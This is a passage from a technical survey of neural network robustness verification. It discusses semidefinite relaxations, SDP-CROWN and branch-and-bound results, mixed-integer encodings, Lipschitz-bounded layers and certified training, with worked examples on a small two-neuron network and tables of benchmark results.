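| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv-4 | 32/255 | 53% | 0.5% | 14.5% | 13.5% | 37.5%, 21 s | 42%, 43 s |

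Without branching, the new method verifies 17 to 57.5 percentage points more than the best earlier method and takes less time than BICCOS. Branching adds 4.5 to 17.5 points. On four of the five networks, 11 to 14.5 points remain undecided, which may be partly due to the PGD limit.

In the SDP-FO benchmarks for ℓ∞ balls, plain CROWN verified most of the CNN-A-Adv images that survived the PGD attack at radius 2/255. In the ℓ2 test, α-CROWN verifies only 0.5% on the same network, although the PGD limit is higher. The difficulty therefore comes from the input set rather than the network. α-CROWN has to build its triangles for the box enclosing the ℓ2 ball of radius 32/255, which is 16 times wider than the ℓ∞ ball.

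On the nine networks from 2025, the new method without branching verified 2 to 11.5 percentage points more than SDP-CROWN, and with branching it left at most 2 percentage points undecided on any network. Chiu and colleagues used the same balls as SDP-CROWN on these networks because the balls were already nearly tight, so the gain must come mostly from the free slopes. On the other five networks, they imposed the tilted ellipsoid only on the first layer. Average margins on those five improved when the slopes were freed, improved further with the tilted ellipsoid, and improved again when the $l_i$ were tuned.

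Tests on networks with large norms are still modest in scale, however. The five such networks in the table have between 4,804 and 6,244 hidden neurons, while the 62,464-neuron result is for a network trained to have small norms.

### The bound for ℓ∞ balls

All these experiments use ℓ2 balls. Chiu and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for ℓ∞ balls but report no tests of it. An ℓ∞ ball limits each input separately, so each input gets its own $\sigma_i$, and the offset contains the sum of the $\sigma_i$ instead of their maximum. The corollary also covers ℓp balls with $p$ between 1 and 2, but with the same offset as for the larger ℓ2 ball.

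On the two-neuron network with both inputs in $[-1,1]$, the ℓ∞ version gives the bound $x_1+\sqrt2\le2.414$ without a solver. The value 2.414 equals the optimum of the Shor relaxation.

For the random layer with 100 inputs in $[-1,1]$ and 100 neurons, the ℓ∞ version with diagonal dominance bounds the sum of the outputs by about 1,900. The triangle relaxation gave about 5,400 and the full semidefinite relaxation about 1,400, so the ℓ∞ version keeps most of the improvement over the triangle relaxation. There is less room for improvement on trained networks, because the best verifiers already come close to the PGD upper bound on most of the SDP-FO benchmarks. CNN-B-Adv is an exception, so it would be the most informative test.

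## Branching and mixed-integer search with semidefinite bounds

A relaxation that fails to prove a property over a whole region may still prove it on smaller pieces. Branch and bound divides the problem into cases and computes a bound for each one. It discards the cases whose bounds prove the property and splits the others. The property is proved once no cases remain, and the search stops early if it finds an actual input that violates the property.

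### Splitting inputs or ReLU states

A verifier can split the input region by halving the range of one input. This works for networks with few inputs, such as the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which have five. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and halving every pixel's range once would give $2^{784}$ boxes. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) therefore splits only ReLUs.

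Splitting a ReLU neuron creates one case with $a\ge0$ and $z=a$, and another with $a\le0$ and $z=0$. The neuron is linear in both, so it no longer needs a triangle relaxation or a quadratic equation. Once every unstable neuron has a fixed state, a linear program gives the exact answer, so the search always ends.

In the two-neuron network, fixing the first neuron as active replaces $\vec z_1$ by $\vec x_1+\vec x_2$. Only the second neuron keeps its slack, and the output is at most

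$$\tfrac32\,\vec e\cdot\vec x_1+\tfrac12\,\vec e\cdot\vec x_2+\tfrac12\lVert\vec x_1-\vec x_2\rVert .$$

The maximum of this expression over vectors of length at most 1 is $4/\sqrt3\approx2.309$. If the first neuron is inactive, the output is at most $\tfrac12\big(\vec e\cdot(\vec x_1-\vec x_2)+\lVert\vec x_1-\vec x_2\rVert\big)\le2$, and the bound of 2 is exact.

| Case | True maximum | Triangle | Shor |
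|---|---|---|---|
| Whole box | 2 | 3 | 2.414 |
| First neuron active | 2 | 3 | 2.309 |
| First neuron inactive | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| $x_2\ge0$ (the other half is symmetric) | 2 | 2.667 | 2.19 |
| $x_1\ge0$ | 2 | 2.667 | 2.414 |

The Shor relaxation needs only one bound to prove that the output stays below 2.5. The triangle relaxation needs five: one for the whole box, two after the first split, and two more after splitting the second neuron in the active case.

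The choice of split affects how much the bound improves. The relaxed optimum of 2.414 mixes the inputs $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. Splitting on $x_2$ separates them, but splitting on $x_1$ doesn't, so it leaves the bound in the upper half unchanged. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) argues that the rule for choosing the next neuron determines how far the search scales. Davis and five co-authors (2026) study lookahead, which tries candidate splits before choosing one, and report consistent speedups in two verifiers.

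### The mixed-integer encoding

A mixed-integer program has linear constraints and some variables that must be whole numbers. A neuron whose input lies between $s<0$ and $t>0$ needs one variable $\delta$ that is 0 or 1:

$$z\ge0,\qquad z\ge a,\qquad z\le t\,\delta,\qquad z\le a-s(1-\delta).$$

Setting $\delta=1$ forces $z=a$, and setting $\delta=0$ forces $z=0$. If $\delta$ can take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints reduce to the triangle relaxation. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2019) derives a family of branch-and-bound methods from this encoding and shows that earlier verifiers are special cases.

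The encoding is exact for any valid $s$ and $t$, but loose values slow the search. In the two-neuron network, the starting bound is 3 with the tightest limits, $\pm2$, and 11 with limits of $\pm10$. Tight limits can also remove variables. For example, a semidefinite bound proves that the third neuron added earlier, $y=\max(0,z_1+z_2-2.5)$, never activates, so it needs no $\delta$.

Verifiers rarely spend that much computation on each neuron. *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019) explains that verifiers use rough estimates for the many intermediate bounds and tighter methods for the final bound, which determines whether a case needs another split. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, uses the mixed-integer encoding only on smaller networks,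 with neuron bounds from α-CROWN.

### Halving the range of an eigenvector projection

The 2023 branching method of Lan and colleagues addresses the fact that a ReLU equation can hold on average over a random mixture of states while failing in individual states. It does not split inputs or ReLU states. For a neuron with weights $w$, the quadratic part of the equation is $z^2-z\,w^\top x$. Its matrix has one negative eigenvalue, $\tfrac12\big(1-\sqrt{1+\lVert w\rVert_2^2}\big)$.

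Let $p$ be the projection of $(x,z)$ onto the corresponding eigenvector, and suppose that $p$ has the same value in every state of the mixture. Spread in the other directions can only raise the average of $z(z-a)$ above its value at the average state. The average of $z(z-a)$ is zero, so the average state satisfies $z(z-a)\le0$. Since it also satisfies $z\ge0$ and $z\ge a$, it is a real run of the network.

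Requiring $p$ to be constant would make the problem non-convex. Lan and colleagues instead compute limits $l\le p\le u$ and add the linear constraint

$$P[p^2]\le(l+u)\,P[p]-lu .$$

The relaxation allows a neuron with interval $[l,u]$ a variance of at most $\tfrac14(u-l)^2$, so halving the interval cuts this limit to a quarter. At each step, the algorithm takes the case with the lowest bound and finds the neuron with the largest variance, weighted by the size of its eigenvalue. It then halves that neuron's interval and solves a semidefinite program for each half.

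They prove that the result is never looser than the layer-based program of Batten and colleagues, and call the method complete because they argue that continued halving can close the gap entirely. However, the algorithm stops only when it has a positive bound or no cases left. If the property is false, some case always keeps a bound of zero or less, so without a step limit the search never ends, unlike a search that splits ReLU states, which always does.

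Halving also tightens the bound slowly on the two-neuron network. The added constraint does not exclude the optimum at first, because $P[p^2]=2.14$ there, below the limit of 3.82. After one halving, the limit is 2.12, which barely excludes that optimum, and the bound stays above 2.40. Fixing the same neuron's state lowers the bound to 2.309.

The next table shows results on the first 100 test images of each dataset, with the average time per image. The semidefinite programs ran on a 32-core processor, and β-CROWN used a GPU.

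| Network | PGD limit | Layer-based program | With branching | β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 200-100-50, PGD-trained | 94% | 91%, 2,036 s | 92%, 2,161 s | 88%, 8 s |
| MNIST, one hidden layer, linear relaxation | 80% | 80%, 260 s | 80%, 284 s | 80%, 0.1 s |
| MNIST, one hidden layer, gradient penalty | 84% | 84%, 6,643 s | 84%, 6,800 s | 76%, 65 s |
| MNIST, six layers of 100 | 91% | 75%, 1,034 s | 80%, 1,379 s | 78%, 238 s |
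| MNIST, nine layers of 100 | 86% | 35%, 446 s | 47%, 625 s | 69%, 461 s |
| MNIST, six layers of 200 | 96% | 92%, 3,180 s | 93%, 3,875 s | 84%, 190 s |
| CIFAR-10, three layers of 20 | 20% | 17%, 3,663 s | 18%, 5,315 s | 17%, 0.3 s |

Branching with the new constraints verified 20 more images than the layer-based program across the seven networks, 17 of them on the two networks with layers of 100. The search can't have gone deep, because if the 1,034 seconds on the six-layer network cover nine programs, one per wrong class, the extra 345 seconds are enough for only about three more. With tight intermediate bounds, the product constraints that Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio added in 2022 did better on both networks with layers of 100, without any branching.

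### Cuts from a list of cases

*A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks*, by Ma and Sojoudi, uses a similar division into cases but solves only one growing program. After solving the Shor relaxation, the algorithm finds a direction in which the mixture has large variance. It solves two more semidefinite programs to find the range of the projection onto that direction, then divides the range into equal pieces. On each piece, a linear constraint like the one above limits the variance.

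Every real run of the network lies in one of the pieces. The algorithm then solves a linear program to look for an inequality that holds on all the pieces but fails at the current relaxed solution. Such an inequality is called a disjunctive cut because it follows from the fact that a run lies in one piece or another. The algorithm adds the cut to the semidefinite program and solves it again.

Ma and Sojoudi argue in two steps that the gap goes to zero. First, with infinitely many pieces, the constraints require the variance to be exactly zero. Second, they claim that a cut exists whenever the solution still has some variance, so each round improves the bound. This claim can fail for a mixture of real runs, which may have variance but satisfies every valid linear inequality, because the inequality holds for each run and therefore for their average. This exception is harmless, since such a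 mixture already gives the exact bound. But the proof also infers convergence from improvement at every round, and improving bounds can level off before they reach the true optimum.

The experiments used networks that classify flowers in the Iris dataset from four measurements. With ten hidden layers, the Shor relaxation certified no inputs, and adding the cuts raised the share to 80%. With 15 layers, the cuts raised it from 0% to 60% with a coarse division and to 100% with a finer one. Each share may come from only five inputs, since all are multiples of 20% and the plots show five inputs per network. On the ten-layer network, each input took between 143 and 166 seconds, and the linear program that searches for cuts took about 60% of that time.

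### What a tighter bound saves

Some researchers argue that a tighter bound avoids exponentially many cases, while others argue that thousands of fast linear bounds on a GPU work better than one slow bound. Both sides accept that the search tree can grow exponentially with the number of splits, as *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes.

The claim about exponential savings is true for some networks. For example, if we add the outputs of 20 separate copies of the two-neuron network, the true maximum is 40, and we want to prove that the total stays below 50. The Shor relaxation gives a bound of 48.3 without branching, using a matrix with 81 rows. The triangle relaxation gives 60 before branching, and its bound falls by 1 for each copy that the search resolves completely, which takes three cases per copy. Every path through the tree must resolve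 at least 11 copies, so the search needs at least $3^{11}=177{,}147$ cases. With 40 copies it needs more than 10 billion.

This advantage is largest when the tight bound proves the property without any splits. Proving that the total for 20 copies stays below 46 requires splits even with the Shor relaxation. It needs at most 729 cases, compared with at least 14 million for the triangle relaxation, but both numbers grow exponentially with the number of copies.

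A semidefinite bound is worth its extra computing time if it removes enough levels of the search tree. If it takes a million times as long to compute as a linear bound, it breaks even by removing 20 levels of splitting from every path, since $2^{20}$ is about a million. The break-even point is higher when a GPU computes many linear bounds in parallel.

The argument for fast bounds also rests on the assumption that linear bounds tighten quickly during the search, because each split removes a triangle relaxation. Whether they do depends on the norm that defines the input set. For the sum of 100 ReLUs whose inputs range over the unit ℓ2 ball, the triangle relaxations gave an upper bound of 55, while *SDP-CROWN* gave the true maximum of 10. Each unsplit neuron adds $\tfrac12$ to the offset of the triangle bound, so proving an upper bound of 20 with triangle relaxations requires at least 61 splits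 on every path, or at least $2^{61}$ cases. If the inputs range over the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 instead, the triangle relaxations are exact without any splits.

### Which side has held

For ℓ∞ balls, combining bounds that are fast to compute with a large search has mostly worked better than using semidefinite bounds. β-CROWN verified more images than SDP-FO on all seven SDP-FO benchmarks, in seconds rather than hours. The best evidence for semidefinite bounds is the table from Lan and colleagues, whose method verified more images than β-CROWN on five of seven networks and tied on one. However, it took between 1.4 and about 18,000 times as long, and all seven networks are small and fully connected.

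The verification competition VNN-COMP tests much larger networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on 13 tools and 3,618 verification problems. α,β-CROWN came first, as it had in 2025, and a new tool called vibecheck came second. Like α,β-CROWN, vibecheck combines α-CROWN-style bounds with branch and bound on a GPU, and it uses mixed-integer programs. PyRAT, which came third, bounds each layer with zonotopes, a kind of symmetric polytope, and splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks. None of the 13 teams mentions a semidefinite relaxation in describing its tool.

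The time limits in 2026 average 147 seconds per problem, and even the fastest semidefinite result in the table above took 260 seconds, though on different hardware. Tools get the same points for any proof finished within the limit and none for a later one, so the ranking doesn't show that tools with tight bounds would still rank lower if they had more time.

The competition results don't support using only the fastest bounds either. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry that runs a PGD attack, CROWN and α-CROWN without branching, came ninth. The α,β-CROWN team has kept tightening its bounds with cutting planes that run on a GPU. In 2025 it added Clip-and-Verify, which shrinks the remaining cases and tightens their intermediate bounds. The team says in the report by Kaulen and colleagues that this cut the problem size and total running time by more than half on stability proofs for neural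 controllers. Tighter bounds are therefore worth adding to a search when they take little extra time per case.

The competition rules describe robustness over boxes, so the ranking is evidence about ℓ∞ balls, not ℓ2 balls. For ℓ2 balls, using tighter bounds and no branching, the affine-image method of Chiu and colleagues verified more images than β-CROWN and BICCOS did with branching on all 14 networks they tested.

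Adding branching to that method takes little extra computation per case. The search is the same as in β-CROWN but uses a different bound. Each ReLU split adds one multiplier, and each new case starts from its parent case's multipliers, so a few optimisation steps are enough. The part that keeps the tilted ellipsoid takes the most computation, so the method computes it once for the whole problem and keeps its multipliers fixed during the search. The method therefore gets a bound derived from a semidefinite relaxation for every case without solving a semidefinite program.

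## Training networks to have good semidefinite certificates

The verifiers described so far try to prove properties of an already trained network. Training can also make a particular bound tight for the network. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) did this with a semidefinite bound in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, before they introduced their relaxation for networks of any depth.

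### A bound on the gradient

Take a network with one hidden layer, and let $f(x)=v^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$ be a wrong class's score minus the correct one's, so that $v$ is the difference between two rows of output weights. An attack fails if $f$ stays negative. Inside an ℓ∞ ball of radius $\rho$ each input coordinate moves by at most $\rho$, so

$$f(x)\;\le\;f(\bar x)+\rho\,\max_{x'}\lVert\nabla f(x')\rVert_1 ,$$

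where $x'$ ranges over the ball. The gradient is $W^\top\mathrm{diag}(v)\,s$, where $s_i$ is the slope of neuron $i$, either 0 or 1. The bound allows any $s_i$ between 0 and 1, even in combinations that no input produces. The ℓ1 norm of a vector is its largest product with a vector $t$ whose entries lie in $[-1,1]$, so the problem becomes

$$\max_{s\in[0,1]^m,\;t\in[-1,1]^d}\;t^\top W^\top\mathrm{diag}(v)\,s .$$

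For the two-neuron network, this is the maximum of $|s_1+s_2|+|s_1-s_2|$, which is 2. The output at the origin is 0, so the bound for radius 1 is 2, which is the true maximum.

In general the problem is hard, because it multiplies two sets of bounded variables, much as MAX-CUT does. Raghunathan and colleagues relaxed it in the way that Goemans and Williamson relaxed MAX-CUT. Substitute $s=\tfrac12(\mathbf 1+u)$, so that every variable lies in $[-1,1]$, and let $P$ stand for the products of the entries of $(1,t,u)$. The relaxed maximum is

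$$\tfrac14\max_P\,\langle M,P\rangle\quad\text{subject to}\quad P\succeq0,\;\;P_{ii}\le1,\qquad M=\begin{pmatrix}0&v^\top W&0\\W^\top v&0&W^\top\mathrm{diag}(v)\\0&\mathrm{diag}(v)W&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

(The matrix printed in the paper pairs the constant with $u$ instead of $t$. For the single neuron $\max(0,x_1-x_2)$ that version gives 1, while the true maximum is 2, so it is presumably a misprint.)

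On the two-neuron network the relaxed value is $1+\sqrt2\approx2.414$, which equals the optimum of the Shor relaxation for this box. The two bounds differ elsewhere. Around the input $(-5,0)$ both neurons are off and the output is always 0, but the gradient bound still adds 2.414 because $M$ depends only on the weights. This makes the bound loose on networks whose gradient is small near the data and large elsewhere.

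### One eigenvalue in place of a program

Training against this bound directly would mean solving a semidefinite program at every step. The dual avoids that. The trace of $P$ is at most its number of rows $D$, so for any $c\ge0$

$$\langle M,P\rangle=\langle M-\mathrm{diag}(c),P\rangle+\sum_ic_iP_{ii}\;\le\;D\,\lambda^+_{\max}\big(M-\mathrm{diag}(c)\big)+\sum_ic_i ,$$

where $\lambda^+_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue, or 0 if all the eigenvalues are negative. The best $c$ makes the two sides equal at the optimum. For the two-neuron network, $c=0$ gives a largest eigenvalue of $\sqrt6$ and a bound of $\tfrac54\sqrt6\approx3.06$. With $c=(2,\,3.414,\,1.414,\,1.414,\,1.414)$ the eigenvalue term is zero, and the entries of $c$ add up to $4(1+\sqrt2)$, which gives 2.414.

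Gradient descent can minimize the right-hand side. Raghunathan and colleagues added it to a standard classification loss, once for each pair of classes, and trained the weights and the vectors $c$ together. Each gradient needs only the top eigenvector, which Lanczos iteration computes. Ten classes make 45 pairs, so to save time they updated only the nine pairs involving one randomly chosen class at each step. They also put more weight on the pairs that most often determined the worst case, which improved both the certificate and the error under attack.

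The certificate takes almost no extra computation once training ends, because the penalty for each pair is already an upper bound on how fast that margin can change. Certifying a new image takes one run of the network and nine comparisons with stored numbers. A standard solver took about 10 minutes on each of the 45 programs, or nearly 8 hours per network, and gave almost the same certificates. As with SDP-FO, a strict proof still needs an exact eigenvalue, in this case one for each pair.

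### What the 2018 network achieved

The network had 500 hidden neurons and misclassified 4.2% of MNIST test images. The certificate proved that no attack at ℓ∞ radius 0.1 could raise the error above 35%, and the PGD attack raised it to 15%. Two networks trained with penalties on the norms of their weights both had errors above 35% under PGD. A network with the same architecture trained on PGD attacks had an error of 11% under PGD, but its semidefinite certificate was far too loose to guarantee an error that low against all attacks.

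The comparison with linear relaxations was less one-sided. In the 2018 tests on MNIST, the semidefinite and linear bounds each certified very few images on the network trained for the other. The later multi-layer relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues left 20% of images uncertified on both kinds of network, so 15 of the 35 points came from the bound rather than from the network. By that measure, the network trained on the semidefinite bound was no better than the one trained on the linear bound.

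### A matrix inequality for the Lipschitz constant

The 2018 penalty lowers a bound during training but doesn't fix it in advance. Another approach builds each layer so that it satisfies a matrix inequality whatever values the training chooses. The inequality comes from *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which applied the S-procedure to the difference between two runs of one network. For one hidden layer, the output changes by at most $\sqrt\gamma$ times the change in the input if some diagonal matrix $\Lambda\ge0$ satisfies

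$$\begin{pmatrix}I&-W_1^\top\Lambda&0\\-\Lambda W_1&2\Lambda&-W_2^\top\\0&-W_2&\gamma I\end{pmatrix}\succeq0 .$$

The multipliers in $\Lambda$ allow for rescaling between layers. Suppose the first layer multiplies one input by 10 and another by 0.1, and the output layer undoes this. The product of the two spectral norms is 100, but the network is 1-Lipschitz (it never increases distances), and the inequality proves this with $\gamma=1$.

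If a network has Lipschitz constant $L$, an image is safe within ℓ2 radius $\rho$ when its margin exceeds $\sqrt2\,L\rho$. The $\sqrt2$ appears because a margin is the difference of two scores. Solving for $\Lambda$ is the difficult part. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still describes these programs as much less scalable than multiplying the norms. *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* (Wang and Manchester, 2023) reports that training with projections or barrier terms to enforce the inequality became slow at around 1,000 neurons.

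### Layers that satisfy the inequality by construction

Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, solve a smaller condition by formula. If $T$ is a diagonal matrix with positive entries and $W^\top W\preceq T$, then the layer

$$h(x)=x-2WT^{-1}\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top x+b)$$

is 1-Lipschitz. Write $\Delta$ for the difference between two runs and $a=W^\top x+b$ for the neurons' inputs. Then

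$$\lVert\Delta h\rVert_2^2\;\le\;\lVert\Delta x\rVert_2^2-4\sum_i\frac{\Delta z_i(\Delta a_i-\Delta z_i)}{T_{ii}}\;\le\;\lVert\Delta x\rVert_2^2 ,$$

where the first step uses $W^\top W\preceq T$ and the second uses the slope inequality for each neuron. A chain of such layers is also 1-Lipschitz.

Several known layers correspond to different choices of $T$. For example, take the matrix that illustrated scaled diagonal dominance in affine-image SDP-CROWN,

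$$W^\top W=\begin{pmatrix}4&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Dividing by the spectral norm amounts to $T=4.303\,I$. The almost-orthogonal layer uses the absolute row sums, $T=\mathrm{diag}(5,2)$, so its first entry is larger than 4.303 and its second is smaller. Araujo and colleagues add learned positive numbers $q_i$ to this scaling, so that $T_{ii}=\sum_j|W^\top W|_{ij}\,q_j/q_i$. Equal $q_i$ give the almost-orthogonal layer, $q_2/q_1=0.303$ gives the spectral norm, and $q_2/q_1=0.5$ gives $\mathrm{diag}(4.5,\,3)$.

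Wang and Manchester cover the inequality for the whole network instead of one layer at a time. Their sandwich layer is

$$h_{\text{out}}=\sqrt2\,A^\top\Psi\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\sqrt2\,\Psi^{-1}B\,h_{\text{in}}+b\big),\qquad AA^\top+BB^\top=I ,$$

where $\Psi$ is a positive diagonal matrix. A formula called the Cayley transform turns arbitrary numbers into matrices $A$ and $B$ that satisfy the equation, so ordinary gradient descent works without constraints. They prove that the construction is complete: a network satisfies the 2019 inequality exactly when sandwich layers can represent it.

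Completeness matters in a curve-fitting test where the target function jumps, so a good fit has to be as steep as the Lipschitz limit allows. With a limit of 10, the sandwich network reached 94% of the permitted steepness, compared with 68% for the layers of Araujo and colleagues and 48% for almost-orthogonal layers. With a limit of 1, the product of the sandwich network's spectral norms was 65.9, so a verifier that used this product as its bound would have overestimated the network's sensitivity by a factor of about 66.

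The image results are harder to compare. Araujo and colleagues reported higher certified accuracy than earlier 1-Lipschitz layers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but in October 2023 they added a note that an implementation error made the original figures inaccurate. Wang and Manchester had already copied the CIFAR-100 figures, and the main table of the revised paper still shows the same numbers for the smallest network. Wang and Manchester's claim that their network with 39 million parameters beats one with 1.1 billion on Tiny ImageNet also relies on this comparison. They report that their network classified 33.4% of images correctly, with 24.7% certified at ℓ2 radius 36/255.

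Sandwich layers for images also require circular padding, which wraps each image around at its edges, and the published code accepts only image sizes that are powers of two. *LipKernel* (2024) builds convolutional layers from matrix inequalities without these restrictions.

### Whether this helps the Shor relaxation

Neither paper runs the Shor relaxation on its networks, but a short calculation gives a guarantee. Let $\bar a$ and $\bar z$ be a neuron's input and output at the centre of the ball. The slope inequality between the centre and another input involves

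$$(z-\bar z)\big((a-\bar a)-(z-\bar z)\big)=z(a-z)+\begin{cases}\bar a\,(z-a)&\text{if }\bar a\ge0,\\|\bar a|\,z&\text{if }\bar a<0.\end{cases}$$

Every term on the right-hand side is non-negative by the ReLU constraints already in the Shor relaxation. The relaxation therefore implies every inequality that the Lipschitz proof needs, so for an ℓ2 ball it certifies every image that the Lipschitz inequality certifies, at any depth and without intermediate bounds. Making this Lipschitz constant small during training also guarantees a lower limit on the Shor bound.

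The practical benefit depends on the verifier. The Shor relaxation is just as slow to solve on these networks as on others, while the Lipschitz certificate requires no extra computation. SDP-CROWN builds its balls from the product of the spectral norms, so on a sandwich network it would need to work in the rescaled variables $h$, where each layer is 1-Lipschitz.

### Tighter relaxations can train worse

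Training against a tighter bound seems like it should give a better certified network. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) explains why this ought to hold if the optimiser finds the best weights. The weights that do best under a loose relaxation certify at least as many inputs under a strictly tighter one, so the best weights for the tighter relaxation can't be worse.

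Training against a tighter relaxation can lower certified accuracy. One study trained the same convolutional MNIST network against several relaxations at ℓ∞ radius 0.3 and certified each result with the relaxation used in training. Interval arithmetic, the loosest, gave 86.8% certified accuracy, and CROWN, the tightest, gave 70.2%. Across four datasets, no tighter relaxation consistently beat intervals.

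Their first explanation is that some bounds jump as the weights change. Take a single neuron with output $\max(0,x+w)+1$, where $x$ lies in $[-1,1]$ and $w$ is the trained parameter. The smallest output is 1 for every $w\le1$. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below by either 0 or its input, whichever gives the relaxation a smaller area. When $w$ rises past 0, CROWN switches from 0 to the input and the bound drops from 1 to 0, but the gradient does not reflect this drop.

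The second explanation is sensitivity. If the first layer's weights change by $\delta$, interval bounds are piecewise linear in $\delta$, while CROWN bounds are ratios of polynomials in $\delta$. For a network with two hidden layers of width $M$, the degree of these polynomials can reach $6M^2$, which is 60,000 for width 100. That degree is a worst case, but ratios of high-degree polynomials can have many poor local optima.

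Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) report in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* that training with interval bounds makes those bounds tighter on the resulting network, while training methods that don't use intervals do not. A loose relaxation may therefore become tighter on a network trained with it. This fits the 2018 results, in which networks could be certified only by the bound used to train them.

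Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, tested the first two explanations by averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights, which removes jumps and flattens sharp local optima. They used the same small convolutional architecture and the same precise branch-and-bound verifier for every network, so differences in the results come from training rather than the final bound. The table gives certified accuracy.

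| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Intervals | Intervals, smoothed | CROWN | CROWN, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.2% | 87.0% | 90.0% | 91.5% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.2% | 74.0% | 66.7% | 74.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.7% | 34.1% | 36.7% | 39.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.7% | 21.8% | 23.0% | 22.2% |

With ordinary gradients, interval training gives the best result in every row. With smoothing, CROWN does better than intervals in every row, and at the two small radii it also does better than intervals with ordinary gradients. At the large radii, intervals with ordinary gradients are still best. Part of this gap may come from the smoothed method's crude optimiser, which estimates the gradient from 256 random copies of the weights. These results support the view that tighter relaxations help once the loss is easy to optimise, but only at small radii.

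None of these studies tested a semidefinite relaxation. The 2018 eigenvalue penalty avoids the first problem because it is continuous in the weights, but a Shor relaxation inside a typical verifier may not avoid it. Shifting the range of $x_1$ in the two-neuron network by $h$ is the same as adding a bias $h$ to both neurons. As $h$ rises to 2, the Shor bound approaches 6.162, then drops to 6 once the verifier treats both neurons as always active. Adding the triangle's upper edge removes this jump.

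Smoothing from random copies needs no derivatives, so in principle it could be used to train networks against a full semidefinite program. The 2018 experiments took 25 minutes per image, and at that speed evaluating 256 copies on a single image would take more than four days.

### How much accuracy training can certify

The best published certified accuracies in 2024 came from large networks and interval-based methods. In Balauca and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, a network with 17 million weights reached 63.2% certified accuracy at ℓ∞ radius 2/255 and 78.8% standard accuracy. Its training method, MTL-IBP, combines interval bounds with adversarial examples. With a form of smoothing that needs less compute and averages gradients over two random copies, CROWN trained a network with 1.25 million weights to 59.3% certified accuracy, compared with 56.4% for MTL-IBP on the same architecture.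 CROWN was too slow to train the larger network. On Tiny ImageNet at radius 1/255, the best certified accuracy was 27.7%.

Later training methods may have passed these 2024 figures. Verified accuracy for networks trained only on adversarial attacks has also come close to them. In 2025 BICCOS verified 62.0% of 200 CIFAR-10 images at radius 2/255 on CNN-B-Adv-4, and that sample is too small to distinguish this result from 63.2%. Adversarial training with a better verifier now provides much of what certified training offered at this radius.

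Training still matters more for ℓ2 balls. Araujo and colleagues list four earlier 1-Lipschitz layer designs that certified 61% to 64% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 36/255 by comparing margins, on networks with 21 to 236 million parameters. In the 2025 tests of SDP-CROWN, the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the smaller radius 24/255 was 49.5%, and successful PGD attacks limited any verifier to at most 59.5% on that network. The networks in the SDP-CROWN tests were far smaller, so the comparison is better evidence about what to train than about which bound to use.
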